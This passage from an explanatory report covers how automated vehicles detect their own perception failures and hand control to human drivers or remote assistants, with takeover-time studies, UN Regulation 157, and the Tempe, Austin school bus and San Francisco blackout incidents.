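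When failures are too rare to collect, engineers can calibrate the alarm threshold on normal operation. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets its threshold from successful robot runs, so the chosen rate applies only to false alarms, and it holds only approximately. Engineers need separate tests to measure the share of failures the system misses.

#### When conditions change

If dangerous situations become more or less common but remain of the same kinds, the limit can still hold. The miss rate doesn't change, because the method uses only the dangerous examples, although the share of alarms that are right does change. The limit may not hold for new kinds of danger, because the new cases no longer have an equal chance of landing in each place in the order.

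Suppose a system misses 5% of familiar dangers, and a new kind that it always misses comes to make up 10% of all dangers. The overall miss rate rises to

0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%

Feldman and colleagues also give a general upper limit that one can calculate without knowing which new dangers the system misses. With 25 examples, the limit is about 23% here.

They tested this in a simulated room, where a drone crashed into different obstacles depending on which side it started from. When the calibration data included crashes from both sides, the miss rate stayed near the permitted 5%, even if the proportion of flights from each side later changed. When the data came from only one side, the miss rate rose considerably as more flights started from the other. This suggests that, for a car, a few examples of each kind of failure are more useful than many examples of the most common kind.

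The basic argument gives an assurance about only one new case, but a car may check its monitor many times a second. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adapts the calibration so that the assurance covers a whole journey.

### Slowing, stopping or switching

The machine usually has options besides handing control to a person or carrying on as before. A designer can estimate the expected loss from each option and choose the one with the lowest. In this invented example, a serious error counts as a loss of 100 units, and the alarm is right 20% of the time.

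| Response | Cost of the response | Error chance on a quiet street, 3 seconds left | Expected cost | Error chance on a motorway, 10 seconds left | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 20% | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| Hand over | 1 | 30% | 31 | 4% | 5 |
| Slow down | 2 | 8% | 10 | 10% | 12 |
| Stop in the lane | 4 | 3% | 7 | 25% | 29 |

Stopping is best on the quiet street, and handing over is best on the motorway. Ferreira and colleagues warn more generally that giving control back to a driver who has to react fast can be hazardous, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

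A car can also combine responses by slowing down while it asks the driver to take over. At 35 mph, a car 50 metres from the school bus will reach it in 3.2 seconds. If the car brakes at a moderate 4 metres per second squared until it is down to 15 mph and then holds that speed, it will take almost 6 seconds, which nearly doubles the time the driver has to respond. If it keeps braking at the same rate, it stops after about 31 metres, well before the bus, and a driverless car can wait there for a remote assistant.

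Sometimes the car needs only a more cautious description of the scene. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a system unsure whether an object is a car or a truck could call it a "vehicle". For the bus, the model could output "signals unknown", and the planning software could treat that as "signals on". The car would then sometimes wait behind a bus whose signals are off, but nobody would have to take over. Other fixes include removing fog from the image with software or using a backup sensor.

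Another option is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't depend on the doubtful part of the perception system. According to Ferreira and colleagues, this is the most widely used response in research, but such controllers are hard to design when a vehicle needs machine learning just to detect what is around it. The design in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* guarantees safety only if perception was reliable until the moment of the switch, so a switch made after the car has miscalculated its position may come too late.

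Feldman and colleagues tested a switch of this kind in simulation. Their drone planned its flight several steps ahead without knowing where the obstacles were, and it crashed in 52% of flights. When a planned position looked too much like past crashes, the drone switched to a backup mode that steered towards the nearest safe flight on record. This reduced the crash rate to 14% across 50 flights.

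Telling the drone to avoid the suspect positions at all times worked less well, and the drone still crashed in 32% of flights. The avoidance changed its routes, and it hit the corners of the obstacles, where the calibration data contained few crashes. The backup mode changed the drone's behaviour only after an alarm, so the alarm's calibration held until then. An automatic response can make its own alarm less reliable if it changes which situations the machine gets into.

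The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. In the simulated deer crossing, the drone left its backup mode only when it was close to the safe route and the time of the predicted danger had passed, or when a time limit ran out. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, once a remote operator has taken responsibility, the vehicle gets it back only after the operator confirms that the problem is solved.

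## Can a driver take over in time?

Suppose the driver of a Level 3 car is watching a film when the car requests a takeover. The driver has to look up, make sense of the traffic and start steering or braking before the car reaches whatever it can't handle. If the perception system fails silently, the car makes no request, and the driver also has to notice the problem. Wang, He and colleagues point out in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) that most research concerns requested takeovers. Silent failures are probably more common in Level 2 cars, though.

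### The steps of a requested takeover

*UN Regulation No. 157*, written by the vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways. The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand", and the procedure has five steps.

1. Something makes a takeover necessary. It may be a planned event, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.
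2. The car issues the transition demand. For a planned event, it must do so early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, it must do so on detecting the event.
3. The warning escalates. The car must make it more insistent no later than four seconds after the demand begins.
4. The driver responds, normally by taking the wheel, and the system switches off. Until then, it keeps driving.
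5. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it slows down and stops. It has to wait at least ten seconds after the start of the demand before doing so, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

UNECE also requires that, as soon as the car issues the demand, it suspend any built-in screen the driver is using for anything other than driving, but this doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand.

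According to *UN R157*, a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the original version took effect in January 2021 and covered only highways and speeds up to 60 km/h. The same page lists a revision that took effect in January 2023, raising the maximum speed to 130 km/h and adding provisions for lane changes. During the ten-second waiting period, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 35 or 163 metres to stop. At the higher speed, the system therefore has to drive safely for about half a kilometre after asking for help.

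The global rules that the UN forum approved in June 2026 go well beyond lane keeping. The forum adopted two instruments, according to the international motoring federation FIA's statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs). Manufacturers have to support their claims with a safety case, an organised argument backed by evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). But the new rules have not replaced No. 157. Germany and the United Kingdom were still proposing amendments to it in September (GlobalAutoRegs).

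### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

Liang and colleagues take typical times mainly from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that takeovers in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But the manufacturers' drivers were probably test drivers, whose job was to watch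 the road, while many simulator participants had been reading or watching videos. The difference may therefore come from the drivers as much as from the setting.

Traffic can delay a takeover more than a phone conversation does. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that the review includes, young and old drivers received an urgent request in light, medium or heavy traffic, with or without a phone conversation. Averaged over the age groups and traffic levels, the conversation added about 0.15 seconds, while heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds compared with light traffic. A conversation leaves the driver's eyes free, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of typing a message. In another experiment, with a less urgent request, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average and older ones took 4.33.

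The type of signal makes a small difference. Yoon and colleagues tested seven combinations, with the following average takeover times.

| Signal | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
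| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Drivers responded about 0.3 seconds faster on average to two signals together than to one, and adding the third made them no faster. The standard deviation within each condition was around 1 second, so response times varied far more between drivers than between conditions.

Designers have to plan for slow drivers. Liang and colleagues stress that takeover times have a long upper tail, so many drivers need much longer than the average. The older readers averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, such drivers would take more than 7 seconds to make a first input after about 8% of requests, and more than 10 seconds after about 1.2%, or roughly 12,000 in every million.

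### From the first touch to control of the car

Takeover time measures only the start of the driver's response. Some researchers end the measurement even earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel, but a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still not know what is in the next lane. Liang and colleagues decided against this measure, since the time to get hands and feet ready hardly changes between situations, probably because it is mostly a reflex.

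*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) divides drivers' readiness into four parts: where they look, whether they understand the situation, whether they intend to intervene, and whether they can control the car. Drivers regain these at different rates. In Feng's example, a driver is watching a film when the car reaches unfamiliar roadworks. At the car's request, the driver stops the film, glances up and answers, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene or just complied, and the answer may reflect trust in the car rather than readiness to drive it.

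*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) measured how long drivers took to complete a manoeuvre after their first input. In a simulator, 38 drivers heard a spoken takeover request before two kinds of hazard, a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, and a crashed or stopped car blocking the left lane. Before the request, the drivers had no other task, held a conversation, or did an auditory memory exercise. Timing ended when the driver had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard.

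Drivers with no other task took an average of 15.1 seconds to complete the manoeuvre for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the blocked lane. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, and their speed varied more. Adding the conversation or the memory exercise made no measurable difference to the duration. Part of the gap between the two hazards is probably because a person standing in the road takes longer to deal with than a car in one lane. The whole manoeuvre lasted several times as long as a typical takeover time, so a system that counted the driver's first input as success would not account for most of it.

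### How much time to give

The time budget is how long after the request the car would reach its limit at its present speed. Experiments often use seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still understand the scene poorly with that budget. The studies they compare recommend between 5 and 15 seconds.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment, they took an average of 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. Drivers with little time take over quickly but also overreact, for example by steering or braking violently. Minimising takeover time could therefore make driving worse.

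Liang and colleagues recommend setting the budget in two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has after the first input to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre. Subtracting typical takeover times from the budgets that earlier studies recommended gives an estimated average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The average takeover time is 2.65 seconds, so the buffer makes up more than two-thirds of the budget.

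Even that may be too little, because eight of the 11 studies behind the comparison recommended the longest time budget they had tested, or a longer one. An experiment that tests only 4 and 7 seconds can't show that 12 would be better. However, a driver who looks up after a very early request and sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse, but they have not measured this.

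The right amount of warning time also depends on speed. One study in the review found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

Suppose a car uses a 6-second buffer and predicts a takeover time of 2.7 seconds for an attentive driver and 4.3 seconds for one who is reading. At 100 km/h, it has to issue the request 242 metres before the limit for the attentive driver and 286 metres before it for the one reading. The car can easily do this for a motorway exit on the map, but often can't for a perception failure, because the object that the model misreads may not come into view until the car is much closer. At 35 mph, the car 50 metres from the school bus has 3.2 seconds, which is barely more than the average takeover time.

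### What a request should convey

In the experiment by Azimi and colleagues, drivers heard a spoken request to take control and continue until the system could resume. The request didn't include how urgent the situation was, where to look or what the problem was, so drivers had to find this out for themselves.

A better request might begin with a sharp tone and a vibration, followed by "School bus ahead, lights unclear." The driver learns from the tone that the request is urgent, from "ahead" where to look, and from "lights unclear" what to check. The tone and vibration come first because a two-second sentence would use up most of the 3.2 seconds before the car reaches the bus. With ten seconds' warning on a motorway, the system would also have time to give the cause of the request.

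The trigger for a takeover request limits what the request can accurately tell the driver. If a second model gives a different result for the bus's lights, the request can identify the lights as the problem. If the only trigger is a general measure of unfamiliarity, the request can't identify a cause, and a made-up one could make the driver look in the wrong place.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which requests that guided drivers' attention improved their understanding of the scene and led to better takeovers. But drivers' preference for a message doesn't necessarily mean it helps them. Feng notes that drivers can rate a request's information more highly without doing better on objective tests of how well they understand the scene.

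Takeover requests can also adapt to the driver. A car could give an earlier warning to a driver who is reading than to one who is watching the road, or add a vibration for someone wearing headphones. Azimi and colleagues cite a study in which alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state improved takeovers. A more ambitious design might ask the driver to look ahead, then ask which lane is open, and hand over control only after a correct answer. This would test understanding directly, but Feng warns that asking the question can consume attention and time the manoeuvre needs. A driver's answer to a prompt also means something different from an unprompted glance. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but it remains unclear whether they took over any better.

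### Checking whether the driver is ready

The car has to estimate the driver's state to decide whether to request a takeover and how to adapt the request. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the system to check that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and to judge whether the driver is available to respond from signs such as blinking or deliberate movement. These signs can identify a driver who has fallen asleep, but they can't show that an awake driver understands the traffic.

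Cars can also monitor drivers more closely, using cameras to follow their gaze and head position and sensors to detect their hands on the wheel. But *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only weakly related to a safe takeover. The review by Liang and colleagues describes visual attention in its text as a well-validated predictor of takeover time that is ready for use, but rates it as "emerging" in its table of predictors. In any case, takeover time is easier to predict than how well the driver will take over.

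Body signals are harder still to interpret. Azimi and colleagues recorded sudden changes in skin conductance, which usually indicate arousal, and counted fewer of them during the memory exercise and the conversation than with no task. The rate per minute didn't differ, so the lower counts may come from shorter recordings rather than from the tasks calming the drivers. Drivers also rated the takeovers after the memory exercise as less mentally demanding than those after no task. The researchers had to discard the brain measurements of nine of the 38 drivers because of a recording mistake, and such problems will be more common in a family car than in a laboratory.

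Another approach, from Sun and colleagues, is to monitor the driver's first inputs after the handover. Their software models a driver with three limits: errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to objects that approach quickly, and a delay between deciding and acting. As the driver steers and brakes, the software updates its estimates of these limits and predicts where the car is heading. In a study with 41 drivers, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions that didn't adapt to the driver. A car could use such a prediction to keep helping for a few seconds after the driver has taken over, instead of switching off as soon as the driver touches the wheel.

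### When no request comes

None of this helps if the car doesn't detect its own mistake. Wang and colleagues tested whether showing drivers what the system perceives can help them notice silent failures. In their simulator, 48 drivers each experienced six failures on a city route, in daylight or at night. The hazards included a pedestrian crossing against a red light and another stepping out from behind a parked car. Each driver had one of four displays, projected onto the view of the road:

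- no extra information;
- coloured boxes around the objects that the system had detected;
- a green line showing the path that the system planned to take;
- both the boxes and the line.

During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both. The car gave no alarm.

Drivers took over in 186 events and did nothing in 32, a takeover rate of 85%. (Six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288 events, so the published counts leave out 70.) This rate doesn't show how many collisions would have been avoided, because the simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough, and the researchers counted this as a success. On average, the driver acted 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. A car at 35 mph covers about 17 metres in that time and needs slightly more than that to stop, even when braking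 hard. Some of the drivers counted as successes would probably still have hit the pedestrian, though perhaps at a lower speed, while others might have steered around them.

Drivers had about 0.6 seconds less to spare at night, and about 1.1 seconds less when the hazard was hidden at first.

The effect of the displays is less clear. Drivers reported better awareness of the situation with the boxes alone than with no display or with the boxes and the line together. Drivers who reported better awareness also took over more often. But none of the displays had a significant direct effect on takeovers, so the case for the boxes depends on whether better awareness leads to more takeovers. The drivers rated their awareness after each event, so having just braked for a pedestrian may have made them feel more aware.

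The green line was more worrying because it raised drivers' trust in a system that was failing. Compared with no display, the line alone raised trust by about 16 points and the line with the boxes by about 21, on a scale where the average rating was 46. Drivers may take a smooth green line as evidence that the system is competent, even when the line leads through a pedestrian.

Drivers in Wang and colleagues' analysis reported lower awareness at night, which conflicts with the paper's description of a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers are more aware in the dark. The drivers tensed their muscles more often at night, which may mean they were more prepared to act, but they also took over less often.

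### Sharing the steering wheel

A silent failure is easier to correct if the driver never stops steering. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering. With shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time, and each can sense the other's force. With traded control, the automation steers alone, lets go when the driver pushes against it, and resumes about a second after the driver stops.

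The 24 drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as though it hadn't detected the motorcycle. Each driver did four such trials with each kind of control.

Drivers responded faster with shared control than with traded control and used less force on the wheel. They also kept a larger margin to the motorcyclist, measured by the shortest time to collision. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how it was measured, since the reaction time ended at the driver's first opposing force with shared control but at the switch to the driver with traded control. This problem doesn't affect the larger margin, which supports keeping the driver's hands involved in steering.

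George and colleagues mainly wanted to measure meaningful human control, the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned and that responsibility for its behaviour should be traceable to at least one person. After each trial, the drivers rated how much control they felt they had, how responsible they felt and whether the car had understood them. The researchers compared these ratings with what the drivers had done.

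Drivers' feeling of control was a poor guide to their performance. George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. They suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. Drivers also felt that the car understood them when its steering force rarely opposed theirs, although the car followed a fixed recording and couldn't adapt to anyone. A company's customers could therefore report in a survey that they feel in control of a car even when they correct it too late.

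George and colleagues tested 24 young participants from one university, and they present the study as a trial of their method rather than as general evidence about drivers. Both silent-failure experiments also made failures far more common than they are on the road. George and colleagues told their drivers to expect dangerous behaviour, and Wang and colleagues had theirs practise with a failure beforehand. An owner who has driven for months without a problem will probably react more slowly than either group.

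### The decline of vigilance

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, declines during passive monitoring because the task offers too little to do. A driver steering by hand has to look at the road every few seconds or the car will drift, but one supervising reliable automation can look away many times without consequence. Each time nothing happens, looking away seems safer, so a better system can make the driver less watchful. Researchers call this complacency, and George and colleagues link it to slower reactions.

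Road-safety experiments fit this account. In one described by Wang and colleagues, a lane-keeping system failed silently, and drivers who had been doing something else responded more slowly and left their lane more often. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

The March 2018 crash in Tempe shows how a silent failure and a loss of vigilance can combine. According to the NTSB, the Uber test car's system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path across the road. The car gave the operator no sign that the system was having difficulty. In the last second, the car delayed its braking, and the operator looked up too late.

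A request at first detection might have been early enough. At a constant 39 mph, the car would have covered about 98 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who began to brake after 2.7 seconds, the average in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped in about 69 metres. A driver who took longer than about 4.4 seconds to begin braking would not have stopped in time. But the system could have made such a request only if it had treated its changing classifications as a warning.

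Without a request to take over, avoiding the crash depended on the operator, whose only job was to watch. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it also faulted Uber. The company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two operators to one, which left nobody else to notice that she was looking down. The cars carried a camera that recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. If Uber had monitored its operators while they drove, the car could have warned her or stopped long before it reached the pedestrian.

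The operator in the Tempe crash was trained and knew that the system was unfinished, but still looked away, so telling ordinary drivers to keep watching is unlikely to be enough. The case is not typical, however, because the car was experimental, and private drivers might pay more or less attention than an employee on a familiar test route.

### The argument over Level 3

Supporters of Level 3 can argue that because people become less vigilant when they supervise automation, a car shouldn't depend on their supervision. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away, but only in a limited domain and with notice before it needs help. Under UN Regulation No. 157, it gives the driver at least ten seconds in most cases, which is longer than most of the times allowed for takeover in the experiments. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops by itself. The regulation began with slow motorway queues,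 where there are no crossing pedestrians and the stopping distance is short.

Opponents reply that a driver who may watch a film for an hour will know less about the traffic than one who has at least been glancing at it. Drivers take over in a few seconds on average, but some take much longer, and a first input within ten seconds doesn't guarantee good control. Stopping in a motorway lane can itself be dangerous when other cars are approaching at 130 km/h. Most importantly, the time budget begins only when the system issues a request. If a Level 3 car fails without issuing one, nobody is watching the road, whereas a Level 2 driver might be.

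The evidence suggests that whether a driver can take over in time depends on how quickly the problem develops. For a motorway exit or roadworks that the car can identify from a map, ten seconds or more is a reasonable amount of warning for most drivers, and the automatic stop protects many of the others. If the car misreads an object a few seconds ahead, a disengaged driver can't reliably take over in time, so the car has to brake or steer by itself. The safety of a Level 3 system is therefore limited by how well it handles sudden hazards without the driver.

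The argument now concerns few new cars, since BMW is dropping its Level 3 system and Mercedes-Benz is expected to do much the same. S&P Global gave commercial and legal reasons for the withdrawal, so it isn't evidence that drivers failed to take over. Advanced Level 2 systems are spreading instead. They come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver control assistance systems, and still depend on the driver to notice silent failures.

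## What changes when the person is remote?

When a driverless car needs help, the person who answers sits in an office, perhaps on another continent. They know only what the car sends them and usually can't steer or brake, so the car has to handle sudden hazards by itself and ask only about problems that can wait. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens such a request to "phone-a-friend".

### How a car asks for help

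In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how they use remote assistants. Aurora's reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), is about driverless trucks. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox replied with letters, and Waymo's describes the process in the most detail.

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
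2. Software passes the request to a free assistant whom Waymo has trained and certified for that type of request.
3. The assistant reviews the request and answers. On average, the answer reaches the car "a matter of seconds" after the request.
4. The car decides whether to use the answer.
5. The assistant returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which may come from a different car.

Remote assistants see different things at different companies. Zoox's assistants can see and hear what the car's system picks up, along with its next planned action. Motional's assistants get the outside camera and sensor feeds and a plan proposed by the car, but they can't see the cabin.

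Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. In others, the assistant answers a question about the scene, approves a plan or suggests a path. In Motional's example, a pickup area is blocked, and an assistant might suggest two lane changes in a row instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. At May Mobility, assistants can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved driving behaviour. An assistant can therefore greatly affect how the car drives without operating the controls.

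All seven companies say that the car makes the final decision. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

### What the car does while it waits

Waymo says its car remains in control of all the driving while it waits for a remote assistant, and that in the "vast majority" of cases it resolves the question before the assistant answers. Motional's cars typically ask for help when they are stationary or moving very slowly. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also design their cars to reach a safe state by themselves if the connection fails.

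But stopping isn't always safe. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argues that the car's behaviour while it waits should affect its SAE level. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it belongs at Level 4. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better description, because the car depends on a person to resolve the situation.

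Some problems need a person at the scene. Motional may send staff to a car that its assistants can't help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an incident in which a police officer had to move a Waymo car himself. He got into it after about 30 seconds, then spent nearly a minute switching off the automated system and driving to a parking garage while talking to Waymo. Assistants also have duties besides giving driving advice. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

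### Remote driving

Of the seven companies, only Tesla reports letting its staff drive a car remotely in service. Its letter describes this as a last resort, for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Operators can also send small commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards.

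The speed limit matters because a remote driver steers using delayed video. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4.7 metres at 35 mph. A remote assistant's answer can arrive late without causing a collision, as long as the car's own system is still monitoring the road.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a similar tool. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained remote assistant can prompt it to creep forwards at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

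### The school bus in Austin

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the driverless Waymo car that passed a school bus on 12 January 2026 had at first stopped correctly and sent a request for help.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then drove past the bus on its own side of the road.

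A Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

#### The question

The car's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the assistant couldn't see any signals. The last of these is no reason to drive on. It isn't clear from the preliminary report whether the assistant could have answered "can't tell".

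A safer version might ask only "Are the stop arms out?", offer "out", "folded" and "can't tell" as answers, and keep the car waiting unless the answer was "folded". The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily, but usually not for long, because the bus eventually drives away.

The car also needs a rule for how much one answer should count. Suppose it puts the chance that the signals are active at 50% before asking, and assistants get such questions wrong 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

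0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 5%

If driving past active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are active is below about 1%. One "No" isn't enough, but a second from an independent assistant would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If the car's initial estimate were 90%, the chance would still be 2.4% after two. Two assistants who look at the same unclear picture aren't independent, for the same reason that two models aren't.

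#### The missing context

Waymo's assistants do not monitor a car between requests, so this one probably had only a few seconds to understand a scene that the car's sensors had been recording for longer. Four cars had driven past the bus by the time the assistant answered. An assistant who saw traffic moving freely could reasonably have guessed that the signals were off, although the NTSB hasn't said what the assistant saw or why the answer was wrong.

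Working conditions may also matter. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and it withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake. Measuring handling time may encourage assistants to hurry, although the correctness measure and the threat of losing certification encourage care. Nothing published so far shows that time pressure played a part in Austin.

#### Why the car did not overrule the answer

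NTSB has not explained how the software weighed the answer against the car's own evidence, but Waymo's and Motional's examples of rejected advice suggest why the car accepted it. Those examples concern paths, such as one that a cyclist is about to enter. A car can check a suggested path with its own sensors and refuse it if something is in the way. In Austin, the path past the bus may have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

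In Austin, the remote assistant answered a question about the scene that the car's software was uncertain about. If the software treated that answer as final, it had no basis left for rejecting it. A car can guard against this kind of bad advice only if it keeps its own estimate, combines it with the assistant's, and continues to monitor the scene. The stop arms were out the whole time, so even after the assistant answered "No", the cameras may have captured the evidence the car needed to stop again.

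In this incident, the handover also made the outcome worse. The car was right to stop at first, and it drove on only after a person told it something false. A company that counted only the errors its assistants correct would miss cases like this one.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

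### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, three weeks before the car in Austin received a wrong answer, many Waymo cars in San Francisco had to wait too long for any answer. A fire at a substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in front of the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others in the middle of junctions. One resident counted five at the junction outside his home. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

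The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent or how many cars stalled.

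Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

Smith also speculates about the causes. The outage may have disrupted the wireless network, or the cars may have rejected everything the assistants suggested. He has also seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry. In pictures from that day, some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive may waste an assistant's time on a car that can't move until another does.

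### A queue of cars

The rough calculation below shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that two months after the blackout, the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 cars. The request rates and handling time are assumptions, because Waymo doesn't publish them.

If each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. Suppose a car normally sends one request an hour, but one every five minutes during a blackout.

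| Situation | Requests a minute | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 50 | 36% |
| 500 cars in a blackout, 2,500 elsewhere | 142 | 101% |
| 1,000 cars in a blackout, 2,000 elsewhere | 233 | 167% |
| The same 1,000 cars, but half of all requests resolve themselves | 117 | 83% |

On a normal day, the assistants are idle almost two-thirds of the time. With 1,000 cars in a blackout, 93 more requests arrive each minute than the assistants can answer. After ten minutes, about 930 requests are waiting, and a new one will take almost seven minutes to reach the front.

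The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. Let W be the number of minutes from request to answer, and suppose that each car in the blackout drives for five minutes after an answer before it asks again. The queue stops growing when

1,000 / (5 + W) + 2,000 / (60 + W) = 140

which gives a W of about 4.2 minutes. Each car in the blackout then spends 4.2 of every 9.2 minutes waiting. If the cars stand still while they wait, about 460 of them are blocking a road at any moment. Cars in other cities wait just as long, although their traffic lights are working.

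To keep up, the company would need 117 assistants instead of 70, or would have to cut the handling time from 30 seconds to 18. The real capacity may be lower than 140 requests a minute, since assistants can answer only the types of request that Waymo has certified them for. Cars also resolve many requests by themselves, which reduces the load as shown in the last row of the table, but they may resolve fewer than usual during a blackout.

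Remote help is harder to staff when the cars' requests have a common cause. If 3,000 cars run into trouble independently, the number that need help at any moment hardly varies, so a company can staff for it. But a blackout sets off the same trigger in all the affected cars at once.

A backlog also raises c, the cost of the handover in the cost rule. A confirmation check causes little delay when an assistant answers in seconds, but if the answer takes four minutes while the car is standing in a junction, the same check may do more harm than good. A trigger could account for this by using the current waiting time. Waymo chose a simpler remedy and began sending its cars information about power outages so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

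### What the companies disclosed

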